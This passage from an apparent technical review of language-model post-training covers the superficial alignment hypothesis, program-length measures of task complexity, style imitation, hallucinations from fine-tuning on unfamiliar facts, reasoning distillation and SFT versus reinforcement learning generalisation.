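A further experiment suggests that the correction mainly draws on abilities in the inner layers. Chen and colleagues learned a similar correction from Llama-2-7B and its chat version, this time using only the base model's highest token scores as input. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 3.7% to 11.1% and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 6.6% to 16.8%. The larger model gained more even though the correction was learned on the smaller one, presumably because it was better at carrying out the steps.

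### The shortest program for a task

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason to tie superficiality to one layer. They measure how much information someone has to add to a model to reach a given score. For a task *T* and a target score δ, they first define the complexity of the task without any model:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\,\}$$

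This is the length in bits of the shortest program *P* that scores at least δ. For GSM8K at 90%, the program would have to contain everything needed to read English and solve the problems, so it would presumably be very long. The second definition lets the program use a model with weights θ, whose size does not count:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

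The difference between the two numbers is the information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that, for many useful tasks, the first number is large and the second is small.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs in three ways, each based on an older argument for the hypothesis:

- The program stores some training examples in compressed form. It unpacks them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions.
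- The program stores the trained numbers of an adapter such as LoRA, usually at 16 bits each, and adds them to the model.
- The program stores a compressed prompt, with worked examples and sometimes an explanation of the task, and leaves the weights alone.

The model itself compresses the text, using about −log₂ *p* bits for a text to which it assigns probability *p*. Highly probable text therefore takes up almost no space, and even a response with a probability of 0.06 needs only about four bits. The length also includes the Python script that runs everything, but not the standard software libraries it calls.

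On GSM8K, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, or 90 words of plain English) raised Olmo-3-32B's score to 72.2%.

Much of the 4,358-bit program may be overhead. The shortest programs were mostly prompts, and the script for using a prompt takes 3,704 bits. If this program is one of these, its prompt takes only 654 bits, or 82 bytes, which is enough for about 330 tokens at an assumed two bits per token. The program is so short partly because the model could already predict most of the prompt.

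Short programs gave similar results on other tasks. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo-3-7B's score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Higher scores required much longer programs. Olmo-3-32B needed up to 151 kilobytes to reach 78.4% on GSM8K, and even the longest programs scored little higher. On IFEval, the models needed slightly more than 1.25 megabytes to reach their best scores.

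### How post-training shortens the program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the search with untrained, pretrained and post-trained versions of Olmo-3-7B and SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Pretraining made high scores possible. On GSM8K, the best program for the untrained Olmo-3-7B scored 1.1%, and the best for the pretrained version scored 67.6%. On IFEval, the scores were 26.6% and 68.5%. The untrained model passed about a quarter of IFEval because the test checks only the form of an answer.

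Reaching a pretrained model's best performance took a fairly long program, about 625 kilobytes for Olmo-3-7B on GSM8K and 3.1 megabytes on IFEval. SmolLM3's score on GSM8K levelled off only at about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference, because post-training had already put into the weights what a longer program would otherwise have had to supply.

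The later training also raised the best scores. SmolLM3 went from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. No program brought the pretrained version to 82.8%, so the experiment gives no estimate of how much information is needed to reach that score. The extra points could come from abilities the model learned in the later training.

These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of instruction tuning. Both models' post-training data included training material for GSM8K and IFEval. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the shortening, and they also ran the comparison on translation and entailment. The pretrained versions they used predate mid-training, which used another 3.2 trillion tokens for SmolLM3, and the post-trained Olmo had also been trained with reinforcement learning.

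### What program length leaves open

No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so every length that Vergara-Browne and colleagues report is an upper bound, and a much shorter program may exist. They also could not measure the complexity of the tasks without a model. It is plausible that these tasks are complex, but this is an assumption.

The upper bounds could be very loose. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes). The numbers scale fixed random changes to the model's weight matrices, and many matrices share the same number. Training them with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while training them with SFT raised it to 83%.

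The gain on GSM8K may be smaller than it looks, because a table in the same paper lists the model at 88.2% before this training. Across six math benchmarks, including harder tests, training 13 parameters raised the average from 40.3 to 50.1, and training all of them raised it to 55.2. But the model had already been instruction-tuned, and Morris and colleagues note that the pretraining data for Qwen models may have included similar problems. They suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, for instance towards longer answers.

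According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap takes thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

Program length also has no natural cut-off between superficial and deep, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues report the whole trade-off between length and score. On GSM8K, the hypothesis is confirmed if a megabyte counts as small. If the limit is a kilobyte, it is confirmed at a score of 72% but not at 78%, at least with the programs found so far.

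A more basic difficulty is that a short program can still teach a model something new, because a program's length doesn't show whether the model already had the information in it. Suppose someone invents a notation for arithmetic and explains its rules in 500 bytes. A model that reads the rules may then solve word problems in the notation. The task is complex without a model, because it requires English and arithmetic, and the added program is short. The definition therefore counts the adaptation as superficial, even though the model could not have known the rules beforehand.

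A related measure looks at how quickly a model learns. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, add up how much worse the model predicts each training example, just before training on it, than the finished model predicts new examples:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\,\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\,\right]$$

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i* before the model trains on it, and *L*_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Suppose two models both start with a loss of 5 bits and end with 1. The first model's loss drops to 1 after a single example, so its total is 4 bits. The second model's loss falls by half a bit per example, from 5 on the first example to 1.5 on the eighth, so its total is 18 bits. The first model probably already had the ability and only had to learn what the task was, while the second had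 more to learn.

A single example can remove much of a model's uncertainty if the model already has the right options. If 1,023 of 1,024 possible rules predict "no" for some input and the example is labeled "yes", only one rule remains and the example has removed ten bits of uncertainty. Donoway and colleagues also expect a model to learn format early and capability later, because a format leaves few possibilities open. This matches the order in which errors disappeared in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments.

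Donoway and colleagues' paper is theoretical, but *Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to real models. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. Controlled experiments tied the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge, a link that program length alone cannot show. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) likewise found that models can learn behaviors they already show in some contexts with fewer trained parameters than behaviors they lack. This difference disappears when too few or too many parameters are trained.

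### Different verdicts on the same facts

Raghavendra and colleagues take the steady rise in GSM8K scores as evidence against the hypothesis, because they expect a superficial change to be complete after a few examples. For Vergara-Browne and colleagues, the rise shows only that reaching a higher score takes more added information. Their entire math training set compresses to about 3.75 megabytes, and a program containing it can reproduce everything that fine-tuning on it does. By their measure, even full fine-tuning on that set therefore adds very little to a model of several gigabytes.

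An 82-byte prompt changes the activations in every layer, so Chen and colleagues would count as deep any improvement from it that a new output layer could not copy. Their own correction for Llama-2-7B counts as superficial because it stays in the last layer, even though it consists of about 131 million numbers, or some 260 megabytes at 16 bits each. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the output layer of Olmo-3-7B, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate.

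Which task counts as more superficial can depend on the definition. Raghavendra and colleagues found that additional examples helped more on GSM8K than on IFEval, which suggests that math needs more examples than format does. But for the pretrained Olmo-3-7B, the program for the best IFEval score was five times as long as the one for the best GSM8K score. Both lengths are upper bounds, so a better search could reverse that order.

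## Copying style without gaining knowledge

Many developers now fine-tune a model, called the student, on responses written by a stronger model, called the teacher. The student picks up the teacher's style much more easily than its knowledge, because almost every response shows the style. A few hundred examples are enough to show that answers open with an overview and continue with a list. But a fact may appear in only one response, and most of what the teacher knows never appears in the responses.

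### Imitating ChatGPT

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) measured both kinds of learning in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 or 13 billion) on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of data, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

Crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. However, the students did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse, on the automatic tests MMLU, Natural Questions (factual questions on topics covered by Wikipedia) and HumanEval (short programming problems). Using a larger base model improved the scores, but training on more ChatGPT data didn't.

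What the students had learned was ChatGPT's style:

| Similarity to ChatGPT's answer | LLaMA before training | 20M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

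The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which gives a rough upper limit. With 150 million tokens, the student came close to that limit on every measure. In one example, ChatGPT and the student were asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. Both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct while the student's was wrong throughout.

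Crowd workers without expert knowledge can easily miss such errors. Gudibande and colleagues also left programming prompts out of the human comparison because crowd workers could not judge them reliably. The 70% rating therefore does not cover programming, one of the areas where the benchmarks showed no progress.

### What "supported in the data" means

The same base models improved on Natural Questions when the training data resembled the test. Gudibande and colleagues gave ChatGPT examples drawn from ten real question-answer pairs and had it write about 6,000 similar ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT itself scored 31:

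| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 targeted pairs | 22 | 27 |

Training on the targeted pairs closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the 13B base model and ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that imitation does little for tasks that the training data doesn't cover heavily. But they don't define how much coverage is enough, and they base the contrast on two data sets and one test.

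Training data could support a test by containing the same kind of question and answer, or by containing the facts the test asks for. Those facts are unlikely to explain most of the gain here, since 6,000 short answers cover very little of Wikipedia. The targeted answers were only a few words long, which suits the exact-match scoring of Natural Questions. The targeted data may therefore have helped the model show facts it already knew, while the broad data taught it a long, conversational style that the test penalizes.

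The size of the training steps may also have contributed. The reported learning rate, 2 × 10⁻³, is 200 times the rate used to fine-tune OLMo 2. If this is not a misprint, such large steps could have damaged the base model's knowledge. The rate rose to this level over the first 1,000 updates. A single pass over the targeted run's 6,000 pairs, at 32 pairs per update, takes fewer than 200 updates, so if both runs followed the same schedule, the targeted run never reached the full rate.

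Gudibande and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their study. They trained only with SFT on the teacher's answers, without preference training, and used simple methods to collect those answers. They expected that broadly matching ChatGPT would take far more data or a better base model.

### Wrong answers borrowed from the training data

Imitation can also make a student's facts worse. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on instruction sets of 1,000 to 326,000 examples. Using Lin and colleagues' token-by-token comparison, they found that models tuned with LoRA mostly chose the tokens the base model would have chosen, with the differences concentrated in the first 5% of each sentence. Full fine-tuning changed token choices throughout.

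GPT-4 Turbo graded answers to 800 prompts. Models tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples scored higher for factuality and helpfulness than models fully fine-tuned on 326 times as many. On medical questions, LoRA tuning on 1,000 general examples even beat full fine-tuning on 52,000 medical examples. Tuning with LoRA on more data made little difference.

To find out where the errors came from, four experts marked false or unhelpful phrases in the answers. About 72% of the phrases from fully tuned models also appeared in the instruction set. Common phrases turn up in any large collection of text, so this overlap alone is weak evidence of copying. The experts therefore read the matching examples and judged whether the model had taken the phrase from an example about a related concept. They found such a link for 87% of 1,000 phrases from fully tuned models and 13.9% of 500 phrases from LoRA models.

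One fully tuned model named the Cheshire Cat as the smallest breed of dog, while the LoRA model correctly named the Chihuahua. The fully tuned model's training data included a request for famous cartoon cats, with the Cheshire Cat in the response. When asked how people got rid of hornets and other pests before insecticides existed, the fully tuned model recommended a mosquito zapper, which came from a training example about mosquitoes in the house.

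These examples are convincing, but the experts inferred the causes by reading. A direct test would be to remove the cartoon cats from the training data, retrain the model and see whether the Cheshire Cat disappears. Ghosh and colleagues did reword the question about dogs twice, and the model gave the same wrong answer both times.

Training on long responses can also cause errors. LIMA's training responses are detailed, so a model trained on them writes at length even when it knows little about the subject. When asked for the smallest breed of dog, a model trained on LIMA listed several breeds, including the Labrador Retriever. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten LIMA's responses and trained the model again on the shorter versions. The new model named the Chihuahua. Its answers had less depth overall but scored higher for factuality and helpfulness.

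The advantage of LoRA is harder to interpret because the main comparison changes both the training method and the amount of data. Both methods also used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, although a rate that suits LoRA may be too high for full fine-tuning. Ghosh and colleagues tried only one LoRA rank, 8, because an earlier study had found little benefit in higher ranks. A higher rank or a different learning rate might have let LoRA learn more from the larger datasets.

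The main results are for Llama 2 models and single questions, although Ghosh and colleagues report the same pattern for Mistral and Phi-1.5. The quality scores depend on GPT-4, and a model judge can prefer wrong answers, as one did on GSM8K. Human experts traced the borrowed phrases, so that evidence doesn't have this weakness. Meta's chat version of Llama-2-7B scored higher than all the models Ghosh and colleagues tuned, which they attribute to RLHF or to better and larger instruction data. Their results therefore don't show that post-training in general makes a model less accurate.

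### How unfamiliar facts can teach a model to guess

Suppose a training response says that a little-known poet was born in Lyon in 1871. If the base model already has this fact, training makes the model more likely to state it. If it doesn't, training can still lower the loss by teaching the model to memorize the fact, or to name a plausible city and year whenever someone asks about an obscure person. Guessing also lowers the loss on similar examples, and the habit carries over to people the model knows nothing about. The confident tone suits the teacher model, which has the fact, but not a student that lacks it. Gudibande and colleagues, following an argument by the researcher John Schulman, warn that imitating a better model may train the student to guess.

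In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts affects a model. They sorted factual questions into four categories by how reliably one of Google's PaLM 2 models could answer them, from questions it always got right to questions it never did. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

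The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Once it had learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage. Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" also helped. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, on short questions without source text.

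Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They trained the models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested them on other facts the models had known before this training. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, accuracy on these test facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

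Kaplan and colleagues doubt that a habit of guessing explains this loss. They trained models on invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds give a model the same practice in stating facts it doesn't know, so both should do similar damage if guessing is the cause. They also tried names with one or two pieces replaced by random code. With 10,000 invented places of each kind, the results were:

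| Invented places | Similarity to real cities inside the base model | Drop in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like names, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like names, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million invented places, the drop reached 39 points for city-like names but stayed between 0 and 4 points for random codes. This suggests that new facts interfere with similar old ones. In a simplified model of memory, Kaplan and colleagues express the effect of one new fact on an old one as

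$$\delta = \eta \, \langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u} \rangle \times \langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}} \rangle$$

Here δ is the change in the score of a possible answer *y* to the old question, and η is the learning rate. Each *u* is a list of numbers representing an answer, with *u*ₐ for the answer the model is learning and *ū* for the average of the answers it predicted. Each *k* is a list representing a place, and the last factor is large when the two places' lists are similar. If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, it also becomes more likely to put Milan in Greece, because it represents the two places similarly. A random code has little in common with Milan, so learning the code's country does little harm to the answer about Milan.

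The experiment is good evidence about forgetting, but it does not rule out a habit of guessing. Kaplan and colleagues counted only wrong answers to questions the model had previously answered correctly. They did not test questions the model could never answer, where a habit of guessing would do the most harm.

Training the small Qwen model on ordinary instruction data, 15,000 Alpaca examples, left its accuracy on known facts 7.4 points below the peak but only 2.6 points below where it had started. Self-distillation, which penalizes the model for drifting from the predictions of its own earlier version, reduced the 7.4-point drop to 1.7 points without lowering the AlpacaEval score. Much of the damage therefore comes from the way developers usually train on new facts, and they can avoid it.

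### Fitting the responses to the model's knowledge

Developers can also remove the unfamiliar facts from the responses. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, did this in August 2026 with a method they call Recall Rewrite:

1. A teacher model, GPT-5-mini, splits each training response into separate claims and writes five questions about each claim that depends on knowledge.
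2. The base model answers each question twice.
3. The claim counts as known if at least two of the questions receive an answer that supports it, and no more than two receive an answer that contradicts it.
4. The teacher rewrites the response without the unknown claims. If too little is left to answer the prompt, it writes a refusal.

They applied this to 3,468 human-written examples. Qwen 3 4B knew 79.4% of the claims that depended on knowledge. They then asked the tuned models about 500 varied subjects (a test called WildHalu) and for biographies of 500 people, and an automatic checker looked for evidence for each claim in the answers:

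| Model and test | Training responses | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B, WildHalu | Original | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% |
| | Rewritten | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% |
| Qwen 3 4B, biographies | Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| | Rewritten | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B, WildHalu | Original | 6 | 7,830 | 77.9% |
| | Rewritten | 40 | 6,730 | 82.7% |
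| OLMo 3 7B, biographies | Original | 3 | 5,347 | 37.3% |
| | Rewritten | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3% |

The models became more reliable mainly by saying less. This was worthwhile for Qwen's biographies, where, judging by the figures, rewriting removed about 7,000 unsupported claims and 2,500 supported ones. On WildHalu, it removed about 1,300 unsupported claims and 1,900 supported ones. Qwen also refused 30 of IFEval's 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing, where factual knowledge hardly matters.

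The rewriting changed the length and wording of the responses as well as their facts. Becker and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with Qwen, in which they varied the proportion of known and unknown claims. Every version had the same prompts, with 1,777 ordinary responses and 302 refusals:

| Known claims in training | Refusals, biographies | Claims supported, biographies | Claims supported, WildHalu |
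|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 79.0% |

This is the best evidence here that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to guess. All three models trained on 302 refusals, but only the one whose other responses stayed within its knowledge learned to refuse often. When the other responses contained unknown claims, the training data didn't consistently show the model refusing when it didn't know something. The damage did not grow steadily with the share of unknown claims, since the 50% and 0% versions scored almost the same. The responses also differed somewhat in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the 100% version and 12.6 in the 0% version.

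Training on a base model's own responses is not an adequate substitute. When Becker and colleagues tried this with FLAME, an earlier method, the share of Qwen's claims that were supported fell slightly on both tests, probably because the base model's errors became training targets.

Later stages of post-training can also reduce guessing. In the official OLMo 3 7B, the share of supported claims in biographies rose from 30.7% after SFT to 45.7% after DPO and 51.8% after reinforcement learning. Refusals rose from 9 to 200 and then 229 over the same stages. Becker and colleagues did not test whether rewriting the SFT data would add to these gains.

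### Learning to reason from a teacher

Since 2025, developers have had much more success with imitation when the teacher's responses include a long chain of thought, the reasoning before the final answer. The best-known examples are the small models that DeepSeek trained on about 800,000 responses from its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, compared one of these students, with 1.5 billion parameters, to the Qwen model it started from. With 256 attempts at each problem in the 2025 AIME, the student solved 70.0% of the problems at least once and the original model solved 56.7%. Doubling the original model's attempts to 512 did not raise its score, so the student could solve problems that the original model could not solve in practice.

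Kim and colleagues then trained a second student only on problems that the original model could already solve at least once in 256 attempts. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but with many attempts per problem it had no advantage over the original model. They conclude that a teacher's way of reasoning makes a student more reliable, and that only new knowledge lets it solve new problems. However, the second student had at most 30,000 training responses, from a different teacher, and none to the hardest problems. Any of these differences could explain the result. The advantage on AIME is also only four of the 30 problems.

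A student model can even learn from wrong solutions. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write solutions to 3,000 math problems. They trained some models only on solutions with the right final answer and others only on solutions with a wrong one. On math tests, the models trained on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right answers, and 94.7% of their gain. They also improved on the training problems themselves, although their training data contained only wrong answers to them. Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on those problems rose by 21.5 points.

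The students also improved outside mathematics, on MMLU-Pro, on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond and on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench:

| Student and test | Before | Trained on right solutions | Trained on wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MMLU-Pro | 46.1 | 52.9 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, GPQA-Diamond | 16.2 | 29.6 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, LiveCodeBench | 19.8 | 29.4 | 28.8 |
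| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MMLU-Pro | 34.9 | 42.3 | 40.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GPQA-Diamond | 24.5 | 32.7 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LiveCodeBench | 17.7 | 21.5 | 21.3 |

Some of the Qwen model's gain probably came from learning the answer format. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing would score 25, but the model started at 16.2. The Llama results are more convincing because that model had already gone through instruction tuning. It improved at science and programming after training on math alone, contrary to the view that imitation helps only on tasks in the training data. Its teacher was a smaller model, so Llama was unlikely to be just gaining facts.

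The 2023 conclusion about imitation should therefore be limited to copying the style of finished answers, which does little for accuracy. A student model that copies the steps leading to an answer can get better at using the knowledge it already has. DeepSeek's success also contradicts the 2023 work less than it seems to, because Gudibande and colleagues had expected that a very large data set might work. If responses averaged 5,000 tokens, DeepSeek's students trained on about 4 billion tokens, more than 25 times as many as in the largest set used in 2023.

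The verdict has held up better for factual knowledge. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gave far more false answers on three benchmarks. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models that had learned from a reasoning teacher refused to answer only 8.15% of questions about events after their training data ended, though they could hardly have known the answers.

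Students can also copy a teacher's long reasoning without learning when it is useful. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared the length of models' reasoning with the time people needed for the same tasks. Six of DeepSeek-R1's students had learned to lengthen their reasoning by a roughly fixed factor, whether or not people found the task hard. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) similarly suggests that factual errors arise because SFT alone teaches the form of long reasoning, but not how to use it to search for facts the model already has. Models trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning became more factual.

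## Does supervised fine-tuning memorise where reinforcement learning generalises?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on answers that someone else wrote, while reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards trains it on its own attempts. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argued that SFT tends to make a model memorize its training data, while RL teaches rules that also work in new situations. Instruction tuning is a form of SFT, so if they are right, it has a weakness that better instruction sets can't remove.

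Three other groups have since investigated different possible causes: training prompts that never vary, too little training, and too little data.

### A card game and a navigation task

Chu and colleagues tested models on tasks whose rules they stated in the prompt and could change after training. In their card game, GeneralPoints, the model receives four cards and has to write an equation that uses each card's number once and equals 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, so a correct answer for 2, 3, 4 and a king could be 10 + 2 + 3 × 4. In the test, the face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, so the same hand required a different equation, such as 13 + 3 + 2 × 4.

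In the navigation task, V-IRL, the model followed written directions through real city streets. It trained with compass directions, such as "northeast", and the test required relative ones, such as "slightly left". Both tasks had a text version and a version with images.

Chu and colleagues first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some SFT. They then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation. During reinforcement learning, a program checked each answer and returned the result, and the model could try again. The table shows the percentage of card games solved, or of navigation steps chosen correctly, under the changed rules:

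| Task | Starting model | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

More SFT on one rule worsened the model's performance under the other rule in all four cases, while reinforcement learning improved it. But the drop from 80.8% to 1.3% is too large to be explained by a loss of navigation skill alone. Choosing at random among a few valid actions would score far higher, so the model was probably still answering with compass directions.

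In the card game, the gains from reinforcement learning were small, and the model still failed about 85% of the time. The gains also depended on letting the model revise its answers. In the text version, reinforcement learning added 0.48 points with one check per game and 5.99 points with ten.

Chu and colleagues also changed the images while keeping the rules. They trained the model on black suits and tested it on red ones, where the starting model scored 23.6%. Reinforcement learning raised this to 41.2%, and SFT lowered it to 13.7%. When models trained on New York routes were tested in other cities, the score went from 16.7% at the start to 77.8% after reinforcement learning and 11.1% after SFT. Sticking to an old rule can't explain these results, because the rules hadn't changed. However, SFT had trouble teaching the image card game at all. It did worse than reinforcement learning even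 under the training conditions, and ten more runs with other settings didn't fix this.

Reinforcement learning had limits too. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT, every run on the text card game failed because the base model's long, unstructured responses gave the program nothing to reward. Reinforcement learning also could not restore performance under the changed rule when they started from a model with too much SFT.

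### Prompts that never vary

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) attribute SFT's failure to generalise to the training prompts. (This is not the team that wrote URIAL.) If every prompt contains the same rule, a model can lower its loss without using the rule's text, and may then ignore the rule when the rule changes.

They tested this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid and can't pull them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,981 positions, each with a good next move as the answer. The training prompts always used the names Up, Down, Left and Right for the moves. Some test prompts replaced these names with the numbers 1 to 4, the letters A to D, or arbitrary symbols such as an asterisk for up and an ampersand for down. Qwen solved 98% of the puzzles and Llama 92% with the original names,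 but neither solved any with the new ones.

The models could have failed because they no longer understood the puzzle or because they kept using the old names. To find out which, Lin and colleagues built a "fake environment" in which the prompts introduce the new names but the scoring program accepts only the old ones. A model that follows the prompt scores zero, so it can do as well as before only by ignoring the new names. Qwen solved 93% of these puzzles and Llama 90%. The models were therefore choosing good moves but writing them with the old names.

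SFT weakened an ability the models already had. Early in training, most of their answers to the renamed puzzles used valid new names, but this share then fell quickly.

To repair it, Lin and colleagues replaced the four names in every training example with random words and explained the words in the prompt. The model could then lower its loss only by reading the explanation. They also tried training examples with a chain of thought before each answer. The results for Qwen, in percent of puzzles solved, were:

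| Training | Original names | Letters | Numbers | Symbols | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, fixed names | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93 |
| SFT, varied names | 91 | 92 | 89 | 84 | 0 |
| SFT, fixed names, with reasoning | 100 | 73 | 80 | 22 | 3 |
| SFT, varied names, with reasoning | 100 | 97 | 98 | 100 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 76 | 69 | 55 | 0 |

Varying the names almost completely solved the problem in Sokoban for both Llama and Qwen. The result for the card game is less clear. Lin and colleagues trained with varied values for the face cards, such as 8 and 9. When the face cards counted as 5 in the test, Llama's success rate rose from 0% to 64%. But when they counted as 11, 12 and 13, as in Chu and colleagues' test, Llama reached only 6% and Qwen 7%.

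Varied prompts alone did not fix the failure that started the debate, but adding a chain of thought to the training examples did. Trained this way with fixed card values, both models solved 86% of the games under the 11, 12 and 13 rule. A likely explanation is that the training games contained no number above 10, and a model that has to answer at once can't work out an equation with unfamiliar numbers.

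Lin and colleagues conclude that SFT can match or surpass reinforcement learning, but their comparison favors SFT in several ways:

- Their reasoning examples came from a Qwen3-8B model that they had already trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning.
- They don't report a reinforcement learning run with varied prompts.
- After reinforcement learning, Llama solved only 43% of the original Sokoban puzzles, so that run had hardly learned the game.

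For Qwen, the fairest comparison in the table is between reinforcement learning and SFT with fixed names and reasoning. The two methods did about equally well with letters and numbers, but reinforcement learning did much better with symbols.

### Performance that dips and then recovers

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, asked whether SFT on mathematics improves a model in other subjects. They trained base models on 20,480 math problems with long chains of thought written by Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions with the right final answer. After one pass through the data, mathematics had improved a great deal and other abilities had improved little or declined, as Huan and colleagues had reported in 2025.

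They then went through the data eight times, which took 640 updates. These are the averages of three runs with Qwen3-14B-Base:

| Updates | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | Tokens per GPQA response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 41.8 | 37.5 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 29.3 | 15.5 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 40 | 88.1 | 40.3 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 19,200 |
| 80 (one pass) | 90.6 | 46.1 | 42.0 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
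| 160 | 93.4 | 51.7 | 48.2 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 320 | 94.9 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 640 | 95.3 | 63.4 | 54.5 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

Scores outside mathematics fell at first, so a researcher who stopped after 20 updates would have concluded that SFT had harmed the model. With more training, they rose above their starting point. In the paper's main comparison, GPQA-Diamond went from 44.1% to 63.3%. The paper gives the starting score as 41.8% elsewhere, so the gain is between 19 and 22 points.

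The dip seems to come largely from overlong responses. After 20 updates, the average IFEval response was 28,300 tokens long and the limit was 32,768, so many responses must have reached the limit before giving an answer. In one example from update 40, the model works on an intractable equation until it runs out of tokens. By update 640, it solves the same problem by comparing two methods, finding its own arithmetic error and correcting it.

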